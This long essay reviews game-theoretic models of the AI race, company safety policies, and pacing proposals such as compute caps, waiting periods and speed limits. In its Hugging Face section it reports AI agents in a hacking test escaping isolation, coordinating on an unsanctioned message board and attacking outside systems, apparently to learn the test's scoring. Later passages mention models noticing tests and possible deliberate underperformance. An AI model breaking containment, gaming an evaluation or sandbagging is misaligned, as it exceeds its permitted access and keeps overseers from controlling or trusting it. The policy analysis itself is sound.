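The essay's derivation is sound, but its title overstates the result. One reader pointed out that for a leader who expects to die of old age, winning might mean living almost forever, which makes W very large. The players may also disagree about p. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the concerned group ended at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the concerned group would be in an assurance game and the sceptics in a prisoner's dilemma. A sceptic running one company will then go fast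 whatever the others do, and a worried rival's best reply is to go fast too. In *Competitively Irresponsible*, Polborn (2025) reaches a similar result with a model of a dangerous contest in which only the most reckless player determines which levels of activity can last.

### How competition wears down safety

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams with some level of skill each choose how many safety precautions to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI then works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

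When teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, a team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. These effects balance when safety equals μ/(en), where μ is the range of skill, e is enmity and n is the number of teams. The table sets μ at 1 and applies the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster, skills unknown | Chance of disaster, all skills public |
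|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too. More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know how close their rivals are, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind cuts corners to stay ahead and would have less reason to without that knowledge. The weakest assumption behind these results is that each team chooses its precautions only once. Real companies watch each other for years and can respond, which greatly affects whether knowing about rivals is dangerous.

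Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model developers who race against each other in pairs, over many rounds, towards a large prize and tend to copy whichever strategy has been most successful. They can follow safety rules, ignore them, or begin safely and then copy the rival's last move. Ignoring the rules makes a developer s times as fast but brings a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains.

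If the prize is near and every developer ignores the safety rules, the prize arrives s times as fast but is lost with probability p. The developers as a group do better by being safe when p is above 1 − 1/s, but they choose safety on their own only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If cutting corners makes them 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Regulation helps when the risk is between the two, because developers cut corners even though they would all gain from safety. Above 78% regulation is unnecessary, and below 33% it does harm by delaying a prize that is worth the risk. When the prize is far off, safe developers tend to prevail anyway, and encouraging more risk-taking may even be beneficial.

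The warning against regulating every race alike is useful, but the 33% figure shouldn't guide policy on catastrophic risks. Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the racers' average payoff. In another version of their model, a setback spreads, but only to other racers. Neither version counts harm to bystanders, so a 30% chance of disaster can fall into what they call the "innovation zone".

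### When ruin falls on winners and losers alike

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that a shared danger, however large, wouldn't stop a race to deploy artificial general intelligence, even though fear of retaliation helped prevent nuclear war. In the paper's scenario, two countries each decide when to deploy. The first to do so takes the prize if the system is safe, but both are ruined if it isn't.

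Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, ruin means a loss of 500 for each country, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. The country that deploys first can expect 80 − 100 − 10 = −30. The other gets no prize but still risks ruin, so it can expect −100. Going first is therefore better by 70, even though it brings an expected loss. If the loss from ruin is 1,000 instead, the figures become −130 and −200, and the difference is still 70, because both countries face the same expected loss from ruin. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which countries deploy at an expected loss. That range widens as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

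Counting one's own ruin isn't enough either. If the prize is worth 150, the first country can expect 120 − 100 − 10 = 10, so it would deploy even with no rival to fear. But its rival loses 100, and the two together lose 90. Tan's social planner would wait until the prize was worth about 263. (Even that planner counts only the two racers, and most of humanity would be neither.)

Countries have even more reason to race when each believes it is the safer developer. If each thinks the other's system has only a 70% chance of being safe, the loss from coming second rises from 100 to 150, and the advantage of going first rises from 70 to 120. The people most afraid of AI then have the most reason to hurry. Tan calls this the unilateralist's curse, but it comes from each side's confidence in itself, whereas the original curse can arise from honest, independent mistakes alone.

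The model's weakest assumption is that if one country waits, its rival will deploy. If both waited, both would get 0, which is better than −30, so the payoffs in the first example are those of an assurance game. Tan answers that the model concerns a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. That may be realistic, but it assumes the distrust that most needs explaining.

Tan suggests two remedies. One is a large deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. To work fully, the deposit would have to be twice the loss one country would suffer from ruin, which Tan admits nobody could pay, though a smaller one would still help. The other is to share the prize with the loser, who would have to receive about 48% of it in the first example. It seems unlikely that either government would promise that. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will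 not slow the race. OpenAI's decision to pause its own training after the attack on Hugging Face is only weak evidence against this, since it was one company's brief pause.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find the same trap among companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When there are more than a certain number of companies, they all race, even though each expects to end up worse off. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. This would explain how executives can sincerely warn about AI while building it as fast as they can. It also gives them a selfish reason to want rules that bind everyone.

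In this model, giving each company more resources always brings AI sooner. When there are fewer companies than the critical number, it can also make AI safer, because companies spend some of those resources on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make AI less safe in an industry with few competitors. The weakest assumption is again that each company makes a single choice and can't respond when a rival slows down.

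### What one company's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between acting alone and acting together. In its model, three companies compete in the 18-month scenario from Gan's earlier paper. Each chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. All three lose everything in a catastrophe, and a company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a large commercial prize.

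| Who slows down | Share spent on capability research | Time to the end of the scenario | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company | 0.06% (its rivals choose 35%) | about 20 months for the rivals | 57% |
| All three, by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| All three, with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If one company halts almost completely, it achieves 27% of the reduction that the same rule would achieve if it bound all three companies. But that company's chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about 1%, so its shareholders would have little financial reason to accept the halt.

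Each company races this hard because it prefers profits sooner, ignores the danger its speed creates for the other two, and wants the prize. Together, the companies would accept another month's delay if it reduced the total hazard by 0.0025. A company on its own would accept the delay only if it reduced the hazard by about 0.083, and the prize accounts for 0.075 of that.

This last figure is the weak point, because Gan did not measure how much a head start is worth. He chose the value that makes companies spend 50% on research, so the model can't be evidence that the prize drives them. If a head start mattered half as much, they would spend about 8% on research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If the danger at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still reduces it to 3.8%, but the prize explains less of the gap.

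The model gives a reason to doubt agreements that cover safety but not speed. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which promises internal controls and outside audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. If such measures raised the share of computing power each company uses for safety from 5% to 25%, companies in the model would respond by racing harder, and the danger would fall only to 54%.

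Economists disagree about whether fewer companies would help. In Gan's model, two companies run a 53% risk, three a 75% risk and four an 81% risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more competitors mean more danger. But Polborn, one of those colleagues, found in his own earlier paper that the danger comes from having a second competitor at all, and that further ones make everyone less reckless. A merger that left two companies would therefore reduce the danger if Gan's model is right, but make both companies more reckless if Polborn's earlier one is.

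### Seeing a rival stop

Companies that can watch each other may restrain themselves without a regulator. In *Racing to Ruin*, two companies advance until they stop for good, and each advance risks a disaster that ends both companies' profits. If each sees the other's moves immediately, both stop no later than the point where the danger of another step outweighs the profit from it, because a company that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. If they learn of each other's moves slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes.

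The outcome also depends on how much the companies trust each other. If each thinks its rival is probably a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race until disaster. Better monitoring can at first do harm when trust is moderate, because each company is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped.

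In a companion paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model companies that can pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. If going beyond what is safe carries little risk, the companies race. At moderate risk they may race or pace themselves, and at high risk racing is no longer an equilibrium. Secret progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a company can build a bigger lead before its rival finds out.

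These results are compatible with the finding that ignorance is safest because they concern different information. A company is tempted to cut corners when it knows a rival is close behind, but it can stop if it sees that the rival has stopped. An inspector would therefore do best to report whether companies are keeping to a limit and say little about how capable their models are. That may be difficult if the limit is itself a level of capability.

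The hopeful conclusions depend on both companies knowing how great the danger is. If two executives' estimates of it differ a hundredfold, they won't agree on when to stop, even if each can see exactly what the other's company is doing.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

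In its place, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has three commitments that depend on competitors. The table gives the wording in force since 8 July.

| Situation | Condition | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
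| Rivals are careful | "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can make that argument | To "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and to delay until it does |
| A rival has a better safeguard | Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Cotra is right that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for acceleration, these two may already apply.

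These promises fit an assurance game, in which each player will be careful if the others are. They don't commit Anthropic to delay when a rival is close behind and careless, though the company says it "would strongly consider" pausing even in cases the commitments don't cover. The condition about careful rivals will also be hard to meet. If there are four such rivals and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it will have strong evidence about all four only 41% of the time.

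In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the change as an admission that Anthropic will keep pace with its rivals even when a release would be unsafe. He also complains that if Anthropic makes a considerable effort to match careful rivals and falls short, it can excuse itself. The current policy allows that only for individual safeguards, and it requires Anthropic to delay if all its rivals are careful. His main objection still stands, because nothing in the policy forces Anthropic to stop when it has no clear lead and not all its rivals are careful, which is its position in a close race.

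OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Those conditions are worth having, but keeping safeguards slightly stronger than the worst competitor's is a low standard if that competitor keeps weakening its own. Armstrong and colleagues describe a race to the bottom in which each team lowers its precautions a little in response to the others.

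In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. OpenAI decides for itself whether a project qualifies.

### Are the United States and China racing?

In these models, two countries are racing if each develops AI faster because of the other, so both can develop it quickly without racing.

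American officials talk as if they are in a race. The government called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*, and President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026 on the same grounds. China's aims are less clear. In 2017 its government set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about adoption, with a target of more than 70% for the use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. That looks more like an effort to spread AI through the economy than a sprint to superintelligence. But Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, has said the company aims to build general intelligence. In 2024 he named the ban on advanced chips as its main problem, ahead of money, so some Chinese developers may be going slower than they would like.

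The spending is lopsided too. In early 2025 the Chinese technology company Alibaba promised about $53 billion for AI and cloud computing over three years, while Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together planned to invest more than $300 billion that year alone.

Tan presents the US-China race as an observed fact, but his main examples of developers giving up safety for speed are American, such as OpenAI's closure of a safety team in 2024. These examples fit a race between American companies equally well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be close rivals without Chinese competitors, and probably none of them would slow down much. Competition with China better explains why the US government won't restrain them. But Lifland and colleagues estimate that the United States leads by four to eight months, which suggests that it could slow down somewhat before losing its lead.

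### Does talk of a race create one?

Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* warns that the mere perception of an arms race is likely to speed up AI development. Whether it does depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, perception makes no difference, because both sides go fast whatever they believe. In the assurance game above, a company will be careful if it puts the chance of a careful rival at 60% but go fast if it puts that chance at 40%, so a few alarming speeches could be enough to change its choice. *AI race*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's guide to the subject, raises the same worry about leaders and intellectuals who describe AI as a contest that only one side can win.

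Such beliefs can be wrong, as they were in the first nuclear arms race. Polborn describes the dilemma of the American and German bomb projects in 1942, when whoever succeeded first could expect a decisive advantage. The Americans went ahead at full speed, partly because they feared a German bomb. Germany had decided that year not to attempt one on an industrial scale, but the Americans only learned this near the end of the war.

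Arguments for racing can also be self-serving. A company that wants to avoid regulation has an interest in telling officials that China will win if they interfere. Supporters of pacing face the same suspicion, because critics argue that it would protect today's leading companies from new competitors. Since motives don't settle who is right, a better reply to the advocates of racing is to dispute the risks and gains they assume. *Against racing to AGI*, a paper that Leonard Dung co-wrote, argues that they underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives.

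What leaders say about AI can build trust between rivals as well as destroy it. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has spoken publicly about the risk of losing control of AI, and the heads of several American laboratories have signed a statement that compares the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Such statements are easy to make, so a rival has good reason to discount them until it can check how the other side is using its data centres.

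## Proposals for a coordinated pace

Rivals can check how each other's data centres are being used only if someone builds the tools to do it. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,224 signatures at first and later 1,386. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. They warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control them.

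The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for slowing down if that becomes necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Someone who thinks AI is moving at the right speed could sign such a request, so the long list of names is weaker evidence for a slowdown than it looks.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps create common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Such common knowledge is useful if the companies are in an assurance game. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, added that pacing works only if it is international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

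### The attack on Hugging Face

In September Amodei went further and called for companies to slow down, partly because AI was helping to build its successors and partly because of an accident at OpenAI.

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large number of AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored. Amodei compares the swarm to a fanatically devoted collective whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

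Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worries about a later swarm that is just as misaligned but more capable. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is a personal forecast, but his view that the problem goes beyond OpenAI is well supported. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered outside systems without permission. Meta has disclosed an incident of its own.

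### Amodei's steps and principles

Amodei's September plan has three steps, which companies and governments can take in any order. Each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law hinders such agreements. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments while keeping their controls on chip exports to China.

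The embedded evaluators would check that a company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. The rest of the plan depends on them, because a rival has little reason to rely on a promise to go slowly if it can't verify it. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others and has begun working with evaluators. This helps its competitors learn whether Anthropic is being careful, but Anthropic learns nothing about them from it, and an assurance game turns out well only if each side can see what the other is doing.

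In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for a US law. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes most of the details:

- Companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and they publish serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, test every frontier model. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
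- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- Companies wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before they use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
- The government paces the frontier, for instance by blocking models that reach certain capability levels before safety has improved to match.

The first principle repairs a fault in California's SB 53, which requires a report only before public release.

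Proposals for pacing now differ so much that supporters and opponents often argue about different things. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sorts them into three types. Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI development. Safety gates stop development until a company has met a safety standard. Speed limits cap the amount of progress allowed in a given period. He would use all three in sequence. Leicht still opposes a pause, but he expects politicians to soon become alarmed by the speed of AI. If nobody has prepared a better method by then, he thinks they will shut down a laboratory or two, or ban new models.

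### Limits on computing

An input limit usually applies to computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how it could work. A company logs every job that runs on its chips, including who started it and which model it used. It converts usage of different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. Every two weeks or so it publishes the totals, and an outside auditor checks them. A regulator, or the company itself, can then cap the share of computing power that goes to capability research. The table gives the paper's invented example of one company before and after such a cap.

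| Use of computing power | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Research that makes AI more capable | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Systems that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

This kind of slowdown is attractive for hospitals and lawmakers because the next model comes later and people can use the present one more in the meantime. The internal-public gap should shrink too, because a cap slows progress. A company could also give the computing it saves to safety research. In Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, giving safety research computing taken only from customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%.

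A company could evade the cap by renting chips that never appear in its logs, or by labeling capability research as safety research. It may mislabel research without meaning to cheat, since much work serves both purposes. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic scheme is too weak to verify a slowdown that companies have strong reasons to undermine. They think auditors could hold the error to about 6% with further measures. If that means six percentage points, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%, or two fifths more than its limit.

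To address the labelling problem, Lifland and colleagues propose requiring companies to devote, say, 70% of their computing to outside customers and 25% to safety research, and to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. An auditor then wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety. A company could still use that share to make its models more capable, but its rivals would read the results.

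A cap on the share of computing used for research also allows more research computing as companies buy more chips. The computing used to train AI has doubled about every six months, and a cut from 66% to 15% is slightly more than two halvings. The cap would therefore put research computing about 13 months behind its old schedule, after which it would grow as fast as before. To slow that growth, a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap.

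### Gates before the next model

With a safety gate, officials or evaluators judge whether a company has shown that a model is safe enough. Pachocki proposes a gate of this kind, with a series of limits that are each lifted when a company reaches a safety milestone. Lifland and colleagues suggest another, a monthly ceiling on existential risk, as a long-term goal.

Gates give companies a reason to adopt safer methods. A company under a ceiling on risk might adopt a safer method even if it needs ten times as much computing, because doing so would let the company continue. It would gain nothing from that method under a cap on computing. Amodei seems to prefer gates to computing caps for this sort of reason.

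But risk, the quantity that matters here, is the hardest to measure. Companies argue for the safety of their own models and run many of the tests, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Lifland thinks the government should have the power to block models, but sees no way to avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so poor. Lifland and colleagues add that a hostile or incompetent government could do more damage with this power than with a simple cap. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June followed no agreed threshold, which makes that worry hard to dismiss.

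Whether a safety review gives society more time depends on when it happens. Suppose capabilities advance by 2 points a month on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a review takes six months. If the review comes just before public release, the company's own models gain 12 points while the public waits. If it comes before the company may use the model or train a better one, progress stops for everybody, and the gap between the company's models and the public's stays the same. Amodei's principles allow for both kinds of review.

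### Limits on speed

A speed limit in Leicht's sense restricts how fast capability itself grows. A regulator might allow the best model at each company to gain up to 2 points a month on the Epoch index, roughly the recent industry average. If METR is right that Anthropic has been progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, this limit would return it to roughly its old pace. If its release delay stayed the same, the gap between its internal and public models would shrink in proportion.

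This works only if the regulator measures internal models. If it measured only public ones, a company could comply by releasing small improvements while advancing much faster in private, and the limit would widen the gap it was meant to control.

Leicht likes speed limits partly because they don't require a legal definition of recursive self-improvement, which governments would find hard to write. A company whose AI is improving itself explosively will break a speed limit however the law defines the process.

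Measurement then becomes the hard part. A company could make a model underperform on the tests that count, or leave its most capable version untested. Lifland and colleagues suggest secret benchmarks and outside testers with access to internal models. Pretraining loss is harder to misrepresent to an auditor who can see the training run, but it doesn't measure what the model gains from reinforcement learning. A limit based on loss alone would have allowed nearly all the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

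### Waiting periods

Amodei also calls his period of 60 to 90 days a speed limit. In Leicht's terms it is closer to an input limit, because it restricts which models can help with research. To enforce it, the regulator has to know when a company finished a model and how the company has used it since.

Suppose a company finishes a major model every four months, as OpenAI has on average since 2022. With a 75-day wait, each new model can help with research for only about seven weeks before its successor is ready, compared with 15 weeks with a 14-day wait.

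elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, distinguish a wait that covers only internal research from a "uniform" wait that delays public release as well. For adaptation the difference is large. If the wait covers only research, the company can sell the model from the first day. The public then has two or three months with it before it starts to speed up the next one, which reverses the order of events with Claude Mythos. It comes close to the rule in *Beware delaying public deployment* that companies should release a highly capable model before using it for research. A uniform wait gives outsiders more time before the next model arrives but no early experience of this one.

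Companies could get around the rule in several ways. Amodei would apply it to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might improve its models in many small steps, none of them significant. It might also run the forbidden research on chips that nobody monitors. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that the use of unmonitored chips is a loophole in almost every restriction on research, including those that don't mention computing. If so, none of these rules can bind companies until they have audited records of their chips, and building that system is the sensible first step whichever type of pacing one prefers.

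elifland and romeo rate computing caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better. A cap slows research at once. A waiting period has more effect later, when AI does most of the research and being stuck with an old model hurts more. They would use both if politics allowed it.

### How much time the proposals buy

The AI Futures Project has run several of these measures through its forecasting model. The figure for the cap is a rough estimate by two project members, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. The other figures come from Lifland.

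| Measure | What arrives later | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days from January 2027 | AI that fully automates AI research | about 2 months |
| | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | AI that fully automates AI research | about 2 weeks |
| | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
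| Cap of 15% on capability research from January 2027 | The "intelligence explosion" | about a year |

These figures come from a model, and Lifland stresses that the distributions around the medians for the waiting periods are wide. The model assumes that AI will soon speed up its own development, which sceptics doubt. It also applies the 60–90 day wait to every small improvement, which is a generous reading.

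The ranking is probably more reliable than the numbers. Delaying a pretraining run sets progress back only slightly, because researchers keep working in the meantime and can use what they learn when the run starts. Lifland thinks the estimated setback of 2–3 days is slightly too low, but even a week would be small for a six-week delay.

Anthropic has adopted two of the measures voluntarily. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next, and has postponed pretraining its next model from November until January at the earliest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the 14-day rule, though less conspicuous, slows development more than the postponement, provided that Anthropic continues to follow it. Both measures gain much less time than the "extra year or two" that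 Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. Even the 60–90 days he wants in law would provide only a few months of that time, so the gates in his fifth principle would have to provide the rest.

### China

The most common objection is that China would overtake a slower United States. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at four to eight months. A waiting period that delayed the United States by three and a half to five months might just leave it ahead, while a cap that delayed it by a year would not, if China kept its present speed.

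Lifland and colleagues expect a slower American frontier to slow China as well, because Chinese companies distil American models and may steal American methods. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing as China, and that this advantage, which would take China years to match, matters more than a few months' lead in research. If China had one unit of computing and spent two thirds of it on capability research, the United States would have nine units. With such research capped at 15% of its computing, it would still spend 1.35 units, about twice as much as China. It could use most of the rest to run AI in its economy and armed forces.

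This is a good answer to the fear that China would race past, but a weaker one if Chinese developers need much less computing power to copy a result than Americans need to find it. It also depends on the chip advantage lasting. Amodei therefore supports three bills in Congress on chip controls, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The controls help with one of Amodei's steps and may hinder another. They lengthen the American lead, so American developers could slow down and still stay ahead. But Chinese developers have named the lack of advanced chips as their main problem, and a government that believes its rival wants to keep it permanently behind has little reason to slow down with that rival. Amodei wants both the controls and the cooperation. A deal that gave up the controls in exchange for cooperation may be easier to reach, but it would also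 give up the advantage that makes it safe to slow down first.

### Cartels and self-interest

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit output, and a pact to delay better products can look very much like such an agreement. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced exhaust pollution, and the case was settled. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the large AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposes another structure for safety talks.

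Most of the proposals in this section need no antitrust exemption. A company may adopt a waiting period on its own, Congress may impose one on every company, and companies may jointly ask Congress to do so. An exemption matters mainly for a private agreement between companies on how fast to go, which is also where the public has the least protection. A pact to delay releases would suit a cartel, since customers would keep paying for old models. A pact to cap research and serve more customers would probably lower prices at first, but it would also spare each company the expense of keeping up with the others. Regulators would therefore have reason to watch the companies' profits.

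Karpf's complaint that Anthropic called for a slowdown while it was winning also applies to a cap. If every company may use up to 15% of its computing for research, the company with the most chips keeps its advantage. The waiting period also seems to have cost Anthropic little so far. Parekh notes that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which suggests that investors expected it to lose little.

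Some of Amodei's proposals are awkward for his own company, however. Mowshowitz quotes him as wanting states to be free to set stricter rules than federal law, and as insisting that a company that complies should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would ask for the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on both but distrusts his larger strategy. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices to win staff and customers. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also makes its rivals build superintelligence faster by staying at the front, and he thinks the safety practices at that "top" are still far from adequate.

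Opponents of pacing have interests too. Ravi Kumar S, who wrote *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*, published by TIME in September, is the chief executive of Cognizant, which makes money by installing AI in other companies. According to Gandharv (2026), in *Cognizant Q3 Earnings*, the company has more than 8,500 AI projects, and Kumar expects AI to bring it a multibillion-dollar opportunity. This is no reason to think he is wrong, but it does suggest that the effect on his business would depend on the kind of pacing. A ban on new releases would leave Cognizant with less to sell, while a cap that moved chips from research to customers might well help it.

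Leicht makes a case for pacing that such businesses might accept. He argues that their greatest fear should be a frightened government taking control of AI away from private companies. A moderate slowdown now could make that less likely. It would also give defenders longer to prepare, which could reduce the need for other safety rules. This argument is persuasive if the public blames accidents on speed, but the government may still take control of a slower industry if people blame the companies.

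### Too little

Lifland criticizes the plan from the opposite direction. He welcomes most of the five principles but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei discusses such an agreement only briefly in his November essay.

Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard for an international deal. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Larsen and Dean take a similar view of their own cap. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use that time to negotiate a more durable agreement.

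Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how hard the safety problem is. Amodei thinks careful work over a year or two could make a lot of progress on it. Lifland doubts that companies will know by then, with high confidence, how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with AI's help. Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the danger, so the evidence does not show who is right.

Amodei and Lifland both want evaluators inside the companies, government power to block dangerous models, and a waiting period. A longer slowdown would also require these tools. They disagree mainly about stopping, which Amodei thinks would risk letting authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first. Lifland's answer relies on a Chinese response that nobody can predict, and if a pause failed to bring China into negotiations, part of the lead over China would already be lost.

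### What companies and governments have agreed

The widest agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It has four layers. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and behavior during training and use, and try to prevent the models from hacking anything by accident. An internal team checks those controls. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards.

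The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee with its own auditors might have heard those warnings. But the accord covers only part of Amodei's first step and leaves out pacing.

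Governments have done less to coordinate. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. Amodei welcomed it. The hotline could stop one side from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, and it gets officials used to talking about AI accidents. It doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, though Amodei also credits the White House with encouraging further cooperation.

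Congress has passed no law on pacing. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Democrats will control both houses from January. Trump can still veto the bills they pass.

California may act sooner through SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December. The bill would impose a cap on research computing and a waiting period. Both would begin on 1 April 2027 and apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. The bill does not yet set the level of the cap or the length of the wait. During the wait, a company could still sell the model and use it for safety work.

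Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but *Analyzing SB 27* lists several weaknesses. Both rules cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and better methods may soon let a smaller, exempt model do the research just as well. Start-ups could use the newest models for AI research during the wait and pass the results back. Each company could choose how to measure its computing. Independent checks of the figures would begin only in October 2028, eighteen months after the cap, and one of the project's forecasters gives even odds that AI will have fully automated AI research by May 2027.
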